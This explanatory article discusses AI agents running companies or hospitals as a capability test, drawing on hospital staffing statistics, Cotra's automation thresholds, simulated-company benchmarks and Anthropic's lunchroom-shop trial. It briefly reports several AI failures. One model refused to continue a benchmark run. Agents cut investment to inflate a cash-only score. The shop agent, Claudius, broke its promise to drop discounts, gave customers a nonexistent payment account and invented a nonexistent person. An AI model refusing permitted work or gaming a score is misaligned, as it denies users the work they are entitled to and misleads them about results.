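# AI management of companies and hospitals as a test of AI capability

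## What running a company or a hospital involves

One proposed test of how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become is whether it can run a mid-sized company or a hospital for months or years. Most AI tests measure performance on a single task. Running an organisation here means making all its operating decisions with no human decision-maker, though people may still do the physical work. A mid-sized company has roughly 50 to 249 employees, the European Union's staff limits for a medium-sized enterprise. The systems that might take the test are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, databases, software or a payment card.

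Researchers mostly measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures how often a system solves one kind of problem. In an organisation, how one problem is handled affects the others, and the consequences of a decision can appear long after it. Suppose a hospital cuts nurse recruitment in March. It saves money in spring but has to close beds in November. Whoever made the cut must then deal with surgeons who cannot operate, insurers who want to know where to send their patients, and other hospitals competing for the same nurses. Each of these tasks is ordinary office work, but it is difficult to do all of them for years without one undoing another.

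The gap between tasks and jobs exists even for a single employee. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher picked tasks from their own work, such as rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with over forty parameters. The researcher counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough to use in practice. Even by that standard, they did not expect to lose their job when AI could complete the tasks.

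A second motive is impatience with tests that settle nothing when machines pass them. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which someone proposes a feat that seems to need intelligence, a machine achieves it, and people then decide that it never needed intelligence. This happened with chess and with the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. People also disagree about whether AI has reached "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the commentator Dean Ball claimed that one model, Claude Opus 4.5, basically met that description, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-measurement organisation METR, was among those who disagreed. She argued in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that the field needs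 clearer milestones. Whether patients were treated and invoices paid seems harder to dispute, though people disagree about whether running a company or a hospital is a good test.

OpenAI has put a version of the test at the top of its own scale. In July 2024 it showed employees five levels of progress, as Bloomberg reported that week in an article that also ran as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward `Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels in the wording of the company's document:

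1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

According to the Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral, a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools, and an agent can spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI's executives said the company was then on the first level, close to the second, and described the scale as a work in progress.

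OpenAI's one-line description of the fifth level does not specify which organisation's work the AI must do, how well, for how long, or who does the physical tasks. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* objects that the upper levels describe superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond any person, although OpenAI presents the scale as one of human-level AI. OpenAI's wording could refer to a single system that does everything, or to several hundred agents that divide the work, each about as good as the employee it replaces. The objection has force in the first case, since no single person can do the work of a hospital, but less in the second, since hospitals already consist of several hundred people of ordinary ability.

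### Who does the work

Besides direction (setting strategy, budgets and priorities), running a hospital involves three groups of functions. Administrative functions are office work such as billing, scheduling, purchasing, hiring, accounts and records. Medical functions are diagnosis, treatment decisions, prescribing, procedures and nursing care. Custodial functions are cleaning, laundry, waste, maintenance, moving goods and building security. A company usually has production or services instead of medical functions.

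A 200-bed hospital employs far more than 200 people. KFF, a US health-policy research group, counted 6.7 million hospital jobs in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital employment by state*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nearly 70% of hospitals now belong to a health system* puts the number of US hospital beds at 913,136. That is about 7.3 jobs per bed, or some 1,470 jobs for 200 beds. The estimate is rough because the two counts may not cover the same year or the same hospitals, and many of the staff treat outpatients who never occupy a bed. A monthly series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hospitals*, compiled on a different basis, lists 5.8 million employees for July 2026, which would lower the estimate to about 1,260. On either estimate, the hospital has six or seven times the staff of a 200-person company and is far outside the mid-sized range.

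The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a full breakdown of jobs by occupation at hospitals owned by local governments. The table below groups the occupations by function and applies their shares of jobs to a hospital with 1,470 jobs.

| Function | Who does it | Share of jobs | Jobs, 200 beds | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Managers of all ranks | 4.5% | 65 | Screen and meetings |
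| Administrative | Secretaries, billing and admissions clerks, finance, hiring, computing, legal | 16.8% | 245 | Screen, telephone, front desk |
| Medical, practitioners and technicians | Nurses, doctors, therapists, pharmacists, laboratory and imaging staff | 53.3% | 785 | Both at once |
| Medical, support | Nursing assistants, orderlies, medical assistants, blood-takers | 13.1% | 190 | Mostly physical |
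| Custodial | Cleaners, repairers, guards, laundry workers | 5.6% | 80 | Physical |
| Other | Kitchen staff, social workers, chaplains, scientists, drivers | 6.8% | 100 | Mixed |

About a fifth of the jobs are clearly screen work, and another fifth are clearly physical, counting kitchen staff along with support and custodial workers. More than half fall in between. Top executives, the people the phrase "AI chief executive" brings to mind, hold only 0.27 percent of the jobs, or four in 1,470.

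In May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, registered nurses made up 25.7 percent of the staff in local-government hospitals and 30.6 percent in general medical and surgical hospitals as a whole. *41 hospital jobs ranked by pay*, from Becker's Hospital Review, gives the newest total, about 1.9 million hospital nurses in May 2025, or two per bed. Hospital payrolls leave out some of the doctors who work on the wards, because those doctors are employed by separate practices and counted in other statistics.

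Nursing shows why a hospital's mental and physical work are hard to separate. A nurse reads a chart, judges that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, decides whether to wake a doctor, and turns the patient over, often within a few minutes. In a profile of hospital work that uses 2019 job counts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the maximum weight registered nurses have to lift averages 42 pounds, compared with 27 pounds across all occupations, and that about 72 percent of nurses have to reach overhead, compared with 46 percent of all workers. Even if software took over every judgement in the job, somebody would still have to do this physical work.

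Less visible functions also employ more people than outsiders tend to assume. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered nurses made up 30 percent of hospital employment in May 2019* (2020), US hospitals employed slightly more security guards (43,640) than billing and posting clerks (42,870). They employed about 179,000 janitors and housekeepers, more than the 163,510 medical secretaries.

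For a company there is no comparable profile, because the answer depends almost wholly on what the company sells. Take an invented firm of 200 people that makes hospital beds:

- 8 direct it: a managing director and the heads of departments.
- 22 handle accounts, payroll, hiring, purchasing and computers.
- 30 sell the beds and answer customers.
- 20 design the beds.
- 90 cut, weld, assemble and inspect.
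- 20 run the warehouse, deliver and install.
- 10 maintain, clean and guard the building.

Eighty of these people work mainly at screens and 120 mainly with their hands. An insurance broker of the same size might have 195 people at screens and five looking after the building. Manufacturing is the less typical case, since production occupations made up 5.7 percent of US employment in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Summary* (2025). That figure understates physical work because it leaves out drivers, cooks, nurses and builders. An agent that could run the broker might be of little use to the bed factory, so anyone who proposes "a company" as the test has to specify which company.

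### Four claims that people confuse

"AI runs the hospital" can mean at least four things, and a hypothetical staffing shortage shows how they differ. Four nurses call in sick on a Sunday night, and two operations and a full ward depend on them.

1. AI assists managers. A program lists the off-duty nurses who have the right training. The night manager reads the list, ignores half of it because she knows who has small children, and makes the calls.
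2. AI decides and people approve. An agent works out a new rota, drafts messages to six nurses and prepares a contract with a staffing agency. Nothing goes out until the night manager clicks "approve". Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop: a person must approve the system's decision before it takes effect.
3. AI decides and people supply the hands. The agent sends the messages, signs up the agency nurses, postpones one operation and moves eight patients to another ward. Porters push the beds and nurses give the care, on the agent's instructions. No manager reviews any of it.
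4. No people at all. Machines move the patients, nurse them and operate on them. Nobody calls in sick.

The word "autonomous" can describe any of the last three. Knowing who decides, who checks, and who does the physical work is usually enough to tell which one a deployment is. A deployment starts to test whether AI can run an organisation when people no longer approve its decisions, even if people still do the physical work.

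Approval is the hardest arrangement to judge from outside. If the night manager rejects one rota in 500, her approval may be a formality that the hospital could drop, or she may have caught a rota that would have left intensive care without a qualified nurse. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so judging the arrangement also requires knowing what would have happened if the rejected decisions had gone through.

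A similar problem remains after the approval step is removed, because the staff who carry out the agent's instructions still use their own judgment. If an agent orders ten times the right dose of a drug, an experienced nurse will refuse to give it, and the hospital's figures will then record a correct treatment by the agent. A careful trial would record each time a worker departed from an instruction and why, because otherwise it would measure the combined performance of the agent and the staff.

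An organisation can also give AI more autonomy in some functions than in others. A hospital might let an AI agent send bills without review, require a doctor to approve every prescription, and use AI in the operating theatre only to take notes. A claim that AI runs the organisation should be judged by the function in which people still decide the most.

### Counting the output lost without people

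In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring automation by how much of a sector's output would disappear if all the people were removed, rather than by counting tasks. She argues that for every major sector, the loss has always been 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve. She then defines three thresholds.

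Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce some output without people, however badly. Parity is the first point at which removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. Supremacy is the first point at which output would rise if the people left. Her example of supremacy is chess, where a person who wants to help a strong program can do no better than defer to it on every move.

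Let *B* be a hospital's output with people and machines together, *M* its output with machines alone, and *P* its output with people alone. "Machines" here means AI systems and the robots they control. Ordinary equipment such as scanners and lifts is present in all three cases. The loss from removing people is (*B* − *M*)/*B*, and the loss from removing the machines is (*B* − *P*)/*B*. Adequacy means *M* > 0, parity means *M* > *P*, and supremacy means *M* > *B*. The numbers below are invented, and output is measured as the number of patients the hospital treats in a month to a fixed standard of safety.

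| Stage | Together (*B*) | Machines alone (*M*) | People alone (*P*) | Loss without people | Loss without machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below adequacy | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 100% | 10% |
| Adequacy | 1,000 | 50 | 700 | 95% | 30% |
| Parity | 1,000 | 450 | 400 | 55% | 60% |
| Well past parity | 1,000 | 800 | 300 | 20% | 70% |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 200 | 5% gain | 80% |

The two losses need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. On Cotra's farm, an extreme case, yields would fall by well over 90 percent without the machinery and by 100 percent without the people. We therefore cannot tell from how much AI contributes to a hospital how the hospital would fare with AI alone.

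AI could easily reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra makes this point about AI research, where she thinks teams of agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks but admits she cannot be sure. Nobody would hand over the work to find out when they would probably get only a few poor results. This applies even more to a hospital that could treat only 50 patients out of 1,000. Parity is also a weaker achievement than it sounds, since the hospital in the table reaches it but still loses more than half its patients when the people leave.

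Cotra uses a stricter practical definition, counting AI research as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent. She calls the figure arbitrary, and it suits some organisations better than others. A laboratory that slows by a fifth gets its results later, but a hospital that treats a fifth fewer patients has to send the rest elsewhere, so its owners might reasonably insist on a loss of 5 percent or less.

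The period of measurement matters as much as the percentage. A software firm whose customers pay by automatic subscription could send all its staff home on Friday and lose almost no revenue by the following Friday. If an intensive care ward did the same, patients would die that evening. The firm's loss would become visible only months later, when something broke, a large customer left or a competitor cut its prices.

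It also matters which people leave. Cotra's thresholds concern whole sectors, but in a test of a single hospital, workers at the power stations, drug makers and ambulance services it depends on would stay in their jobs. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate whether AI systems could sustain and multiply themselves if every human died. A test of one hospital doesn't require removing everyone, but it does need to count contractors, because a hospital that dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company has reduced its payroll without automating any work.

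Cotra's method can also be applied when AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work. The thought experiment then removes only the human decision-makers and keeps the porters, nurses and surgeons, who follow an AI agent's instructions. Suppose a hospital that normally treats 1,000 patients would treat 700 without its human decision-makers and none without any people. The loss is 30 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. The AI system is then some way towards running the hospital, even though it cannot do the physical work.

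### The last employee

A threshold on lost output also avoids a problem with the phrase "full automation". Taken literally, the phrase means that no person remains, so one low-paid employee is enough to prevent it. Suppose machines do everything in a hospital except the work of one woman at the front desk, who sits with bereaved families. She costs very little and families value her, so the hospital has no reason to let her go. By the literal standard, the hospital might never become fully automated, and a forecast of full automation would be wrong for as long as she kept her job.

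Such people may be common. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* (TAI is transformative AI) argues that some human jobs would survive even if AI could outperform people in all cognitive and physical labour. The date the last person leaves an organisation would then depend on wages, customers' tastes and habit, as well as what the machines can do.

Lost output is a more useful measure than headcount, because two hospitals with one employee each can depend on that employee to very different degrees. If the only employee is the woman at the front desk and she leaves, the hospital treats perhaps 998 patients instead of 1,000. That is a loss of 0.2 percent, so the hospital passes under any sensible threshold. If the only employee is a surgeon who performs the operations that no machine can, and 400 of the 1,000 patients need her, the hospital loses 40 percent of its output when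 she leaves, and it fails.

The last employee may be there because the law requires a human officer at the head of the organisation, even one with few real duties. If that person leaves, the hospital loses its licence and shuts. The measured loss is then 100 percent, although the machines are as capable as before. To measure capability, the thought experiment has to remove the officer's work but keep the officer's signature.

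## Setting strategy and budgets: results from simulated companies

Researchers test AI agents as managers in simulated companies, where a computer program simulates the customers, the competitors and the economy. Replacing a real firm's managers with an agent for a year could show how much the firm would lose without them, but few owners would risk it, and the trial would yield only one result. In a simulation, nobody has to approve the agent's decisions and the program executes them exactly, so these tests isolate direction from the rest of an organisation's work.

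### How CEO-Bench works

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-BENCH* (2026), from Princeton University, puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software subscription company. Weichsel (2026) announced a separate "CEO Bench" of financial and operational tasks set in the records of a fictional sleep brand, and the paper *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* also uses the name for different work.

NovaMind starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops. Each simulated week, the agent can take as many steps as it likes using 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, rent computing capacity, pay for market research, post on a simulated social network and bargain with large customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables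 that hold orders, subscriptions, support requests and the cash ledger. The agent does all this by writing and running short computer programs. At the start of every week, the test erases the agent's working history, except for its instructions and a file of notes it keeps.

The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. Every customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality that they will accept at each price. They subscribe if the product is good enough for the price, and they use the same rule to decide whether to stay, switch plans or cancel when their next bill comes. The agent never sees these preferences and has to infer them from sign-ups, cancellations, complaints and payments. The complaints are a skewed sample, because large customers and unhappy ones post more often.

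Competitors improve their products from time to time, which raises customers' expectations. Some of these improvements come on a schedule, and others copy part of what NovaMind has achieved. General product improvements are easier to copy than those aimed at a single customer group. The economy also expands and contracts, and the agent receives only delayed averages of economic conditions.

### A budget cut that looks like a success

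Chen and colleagues compute NovaMind's cash each day from two sources of income and eleven kinds of cost. In simplified form:

*C*(tomorrow) = *C*(today) + *S* + *A* − *R* − *G*

*C* is cash, *S* is subscription payments, and *A* is income from advertisements shown inside the product. *R* is the cost of running the service, meaning capacity, computing and customer support. *G* is spending on growth, meaning product development, research and advertising for new customers. Cutting *G* raises cash the same day but affects *S* weeks later, when customers who have become dissatisfied reach their next bill.

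Suppose, using invented numbers, that NovaMind has $600,000 in cash and 12,000 subscribers who each pay $25 a month, which brings in $300,000 a month. It spends $180,000 a month on development and $90,000 on everything else, so its cash grows by $30,000 a month. The agent then stops all development, and we assume other costs stay the same. For a month no customers leave, because the product is as good as before. Then a competitor improves its product, customers' expectations rise, and NovaMind's customers start to cancel.

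| Month | Paying customers after the cut | Cash if development continues | Cash after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | $630,000 | $810,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | $660,000 | $920,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | $690,000 | $930,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | $720,000 | $890,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | $750,000 | $825,000 |
| 6 | 0 | $780,000 | $735,000 |

After three months, the company has $240,000 more than it would have had otherwise, but it has lost two-thirds of its customers. An agent that judges the decision by the bank balance will conclude that it worked. By the time the balance shows that it failed, little of the business is left to repair, and the cancellations have damaged the company's reputation, so each dollar of advertising brings in fewer new customers.

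The opposite mistake is also possible, because sound investments look like losses at first. In the best run Chen and colleagues describe for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 and later grew to $12.6 million.

The table can also mislead because of how the test is scored. If the simulation had ended after month five, the cut would have been the right decision. CEO-Bench counts only cash, so on day 500 a company with no customers and an outdated product scores as well as a healthy one with the same bank balance. An agent can therefore score better by stopping investment some months before the end, which would harm a real firm that expects to exist next year.

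### Results in June and July

The table below gives the results for June 2026. Most come from the paper, but the row for Claude Fable 5 comes from *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. That row covers two runs, while the other models had three each. The rule-based baseline is a simple fixed program that manages the same company without a language model.

| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Best run |
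|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 2 | $47.1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 3 | $27.8 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $21.3 million |
| Rule-based baseline | none | $15.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 3 | $390,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 3 | $98,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 3 | $70,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt on day 324 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt on day 231 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt on day 226 |
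| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt on day 176 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt on day 37 |

On these figures, three models beat the fixed program, at least in their best runs. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* accordingly reported that the program beat nearly all the models. In the July 2026 version, the program beats every model, and only Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finish above their starting cash.

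Chen and colleagues give no reason for the change. The baseline, a fixed program, still totals $15.8 million, while Fable 5's best run has dropped from $47.1 million to $12.6 million. Changed rules could explain the drop if they affected something the baseline never does, such as bargaining with large customers. Luck could also explain part of it. The June figure for Fable 5 was doubtful in any case, because it was partly another model's work. According to the project page, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-Bench* (2026), one run stopped because Fable 5 refused to continue, and in the other two Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that Fable 5 refused. The July ranking is the one to use, though any particular total may be unreliable.

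Judging the models by their best run also overstates how well they perform. GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. In June, Fable 5 was the only model that ended above $1 million more than once. Opus 4.8 never went bankrupt, but it ended two of its three runs with less money than it started with.

All these runs took place in the same market, because Chen and colleagues always used 42 as the seed, the starting number from which a simulator draws its random events. The gap between GPT-5.5's fortune and its bankruptcies therefore came mainly from differences in the model's own choices. These runs don't show how any model would do in a different market. Three runs also give little evidence about reliability, since a model that goes bankrupt 60 percent of the time would still survive all three about once in sixteen tries.

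A model's performance also depends on the software around it. When Chen and colleagues replaced their own minimal set-up with Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools, the same models took fewer actions and made less money. The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, caused this. A company that hired an "AI chief executive" would be buying both the model and its surrounding software, so it would learn little from a score for the model alone.

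### How good is the fixed program?

The fixed program responds to little of what happens to the company. It sets three permanent prices ($12, $25 and $55 a month) on the first day. It sells to a single customer group, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, spends $750 a day on advertising to it. Support spending rises with the number of subscribers, and computing capacity follows recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, the program stops optional spending until cash rises above that level. It does no market research, reads no complaints and never bargains.

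Such a program avoids the error in the budget table because it doesn't check the bank balance until the money has nearly run out. It keeps investing through the months when investment seems to be failing. That alone may account for much of its success, which reflects poorly on agents that can write their own financial forecasts.

The comparison favored the program in two ways, however. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on seed 42 and compared the best one with models that had no practice on that seed. They also had the program advertise through the most effective of five channels, which they identified from a simulator table that the agents cannot see. In June, the stronger models put a larger share of their advertising into the best channel than the others did, but most models put in less than the 20 percent that random choice would give.

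The program's overall plan also reflects inside knowledge. Spending on a single group pays off in CEO-Bench because it is harder for competitors to copy, and the program puts 97 percent of its development money into one group. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the strongest models in the June paper, inferred a similar strategy from the data and put almost 90 percent into one group. Most of the other models put in less than half.

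The baseline shows that a simple plan can earn $15.8 million in this market and that the July models did not find one as good. To show that a simple program would also manage an unfamiliar company better than those models, the researchers would still have to choose the program on one set of markets and score it on others.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a perfectly managed NovaMind could end with about $2.2 billion. The baseline earns 0.7 percent of that. They assumed that the company wins and keeps all 26 groups, then cut the result by about half to allow for friction, a discount they chose themselves. Nobody has found a strategy that comes close to the estimate, so it indicates only that the best scores so far are probably low.

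### Competing against other AI managers

*CEO ARENA* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula-driven competitors in CEO-Bench with other agents. Eight companies start with $500,000 each and sell similar products in a shared market for 500 days. Every seven days their agents set prices, order stock, fund marketing and development, and bid for large contracts, without seeing one another's accounts.

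The market has a limited number of purchases to share out, about 690 a day. In simplified form, the chance that a customer chooses company *i* is

*P*(*i*) = *w*(*i*) / (*w*(0) + *w*(1) + … + *w*(8))

where *w* measures how attractive each offer is and *w*(0) stands for buying nothing. If all nine options are equally attractive, each company makes one-ninth of the possible sales, or 77 a day. If one company doubles its attractiveness, its share rises to two-tenths, or 138 sales. Of the 61 extra sales, about 54 come from its seven rivals and 8 from people who would have bought nothing (the figures are rounded). Most of what a company wins in this market, another company loses.

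To separate skill from luck, Yan and colleagues ran each market again with one agent replaced by a fixed program, Rule CEO. The other seven agents kept their companies and faced the same random draws. Nine line-ups, each run with three seeds, made 27 markets and 216 company results, or 24 for each manager. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value.

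Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars. The last two columns show the average change when the agent replaced Rule CEO.

| Manager | Average score | Bankrupt, of 24 | Own gain over Rule CEO | Effect on the seven rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 0 | +116 | +350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 0 | +132 | −221 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 0 | +23 | +134 |
| Rule CEO | −47 | 0 | – | – |
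| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | +14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −53 | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −180 |

Rule CEO comes fourth of nine. It loses money, but five of the language models lose more. In the direct comparison, where each agent was placed in the same company and market as Rule CEO, four agents did better than the program and four did worse. Yan and colleagues chose their program in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, which makes it a fairer comparison than the program in CEO-Bench. They ran that search with nine companies and the final test with eight, so the program may not have performed at its best in the test.

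GPT-5.6 Sol beats a fixed program here but loses to one in CEO-Bench. The results are compatible because the programs and markets are different. The strongest models now seem able to beat a fixed plan that nobody has tuned to the market, although the profits are small and only two agents earn them dependably. When the researchers repeated the runs on one seed, Qwen's average moved between profit and loss. The 24 results per agent are also not fully independent, since they all come from three seeds and overlapping groups of rivals.

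The last column matters for measuring automation by the output of a whole sector, as Cotra does. Sol raised its own company's result by $132,000 but lowered its rivals' results by $221,000, so the market as a whole was worse off. Astra raised its own company's result by almost as much, while its rivals' losses shrank. The researchers hypothesize from the accounts that Sol spent heavily on marketing and drew more orders from its rivals, whereas Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity, and its rivals cut their own spending by more than they lost in sales. On a test that scores one company at a time, the two agents would get similar scores.

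CoffeeBench, another simulated market from 2026, tests a single AI-run coffee roaster. Yan and colleagues describe the other companies as background agents of fixed types, so the test measures how the roaster copes with its surroundings and provides less evidence about what happens when every company has a new manager.

### Staff, payroll and dishonest clients

Neither NovaMind nor the companies in CEO Arena have employees for the agent to manage. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent does manage employees. It runs a small technical firm for a simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed group of employees, picking contracts from a marketplace and assigning people to them. Employees have different strengths, and a senior one may be fast at one kind of work and slow at another. Each completed contract raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so the payroll only grows. A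 missed deadline costs 35 percent of the contract's price.

About a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts their contract, they add work until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. They pay as well as honest clients, and the agent can recognise them only from its own record of failures.

The harm from accepting every contract is easy to miss at first because the firm still has positive income every month. Suppose that every contract is worth $10,000, and that the firm completes all the honest ones and fails all the dishonest ones, which make up 32 percent of the market. Of 100 contracts, 68 bring in $680,000 and 32 incur $112,000 in penalties, leaving $568,000 before wages. An agent that avoided dishonest clients and filled its time with honest work would take in $1 million. The careless agent earns 43 percent less, which may leave it unable to pay its staff.

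He and colleagues tested 12 models on three seeds each. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the computing cost, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Two more made a profit on average. The other seven finished below their starting cash, and several went bankrupt at least once. Dishonest clients caused 47 percent of the bankruptcies.

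The models date from early 2026 and several have successors, so the ranking is already old. The researchers' own baseline is also easier to beat than the programs discussed above. It repeatedly takes the best-paid contract available and puts the whole staff on it, with no safeguard against dishonest clients.

### Where the agents go wrong

Some agents stop managing once the company's survival seems secure. In CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 responded to most setbacks by cutting spending. This kept its company alive for 500 days in all three runs, but left it with at most $390,000 of its initial $1 million. Opus 4.8 tried many strategies early on and built up a reserve, then switched to what it called "harvesting" in its notes. It cut expenses, left its strategy unchanged, and had no customers by the middle of the simulation. The scoring rule rewards harvesting near the end, but starting with about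 eight months left gives up most of the income that a working business could still earn. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its plans late in the run.

Other agents take on too much at once. In YC-Bench, a contract's deadline starts to run when the agent accepts it. Suppose two contracts would each occupy the whole staff for a month, and each is due six weeks after it is accepted. If the agent accepts both on the same day and splits the staff between them, both finish after two months and the firm pays two penalties. If it accepts the second after finishing the first, it meets both deadlines. He et al. found that this kind of overcommitment was among the main reasons for missed deadlines, along with assigning people work they were bad at.

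Reading uncertain data is a more general weakness. Most models in CEO-Bench chose advertising channels worse than chance, and half of those in YC-Bench accepted work from dishonest clients more often than an agent choosing at random would. Results below chance suggest that something misled these agents, and in YC-Bench it was probably the attractive pay that dishonest clients offer. The best agents in CEO-Bench did much better. GPT-5.5 searched the records of past negotiations to estimate what large customers would pay, and Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulation to predict its cash under four scenarios, ranging from disastrous to optimistic.

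Chen and colleagues tried to measure such skills separately. Every week they asked each agent to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, and the stronger models made smaller errors in the first month, when most companies were still operating. This is a sound measure because the forecast can be checked against the company's actual cash. The researchers also measured planning by how often an agent wrote the word "if", and alertness by how soon the word "competitor" appeared in its files. These two measures are weaker because an agent can write either word without acting on it.

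Poor memory explains some of the failures, and the tests are partly responsible for it. YC-Bench deletes everything but the last 20 exchanges and whatever the agent writes on a notepad, whereas a human manager would remember a client who had cheated them three months earlier without writing the name down. Good use of the notepad predicted success better than any other factor the researchers looked at, but only six of the 30 runs whose notes they examined contained a list of clients worth working for.

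Other trials in CEO-Bench suggest that the changing market causes more of this trouble than the length of the task. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models so, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. Removing the competitors made the full 500 days much easier. Many of these agents could run a company for a long time in a stable market, but they have trouble when the market changes and a plan that worked last month stops working.

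### From a software start-up to a firm of 200

None of these results shows whether the agents manage better or worse than people. Chen and colleagues write that an agent in CEO-Bench faces the same challenges as a human chief executive, but they report no human score. CEO Arena and YC-Bench also compare agents only with simple programs. An experienced manager might earn $100 million from NovaMind, or go bankrupt by day 200 after misreading the same database. A few dozen managers would need to run the same simulations before a score below the baseline could be interpreted as below human level.

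A simulator also gives its agents a business that is known to work. NovaMind's product and customer groups already exist, and its advertising brings in customers at hidden rates. Founders of a real company cannot be sure that their business will work. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents think up businesses and sell to the public, one venture selling printed funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503.

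Chen and colleagues reduce NovaMind's product to a single quality score because they found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing it. They also leave out legal compliance, security and fundraising. NovaMind has no employees, so "support" and "development" are amounts of money that a formula converts into results. In the previous section's invented bed factory, a decision to improve the product would involve designers, production workers, a late supplier, and perhaps a department head who thinks it is a bad idea. YC-Bench has employees, but the agent cannot hire or dismiss them, and they never resign.

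The simulations are more like an insurance broker or a small software firm than a factory, and least like a hospital. The winning program in CEO-Bench got its $15.8 million by serving one profitable group of customers and ignoring the other 25. A hospital with an emergency department cannot choose its patients that way. Its managers have to divide a fixed budget among people who all need treatment, and the year-end bank balance would be a poor measure of how well they had done it.

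## Real shops and start-ups managed by AI agents

AI agents have also managed a few real businesses, all tiny, with customers who bargain, a landlord to pay and employees who arrive late. Andon Labs, the start-up behind the million-dollar benchmark in the last section, set up most of them. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for outside companies wanting to use the same software, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Much of the evidence therefore comes from a company that benefits if the experiments look good, though it has published many embarrassing results.

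### A shop in an office lunchroom

Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet where customers paid. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and none of its emails reached anyone outside the experiment.

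The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which became popular after a customer requested one as a joke, and which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

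On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what caused this behaviour or how the agent recovered, and cites the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models can be over long periods of work.

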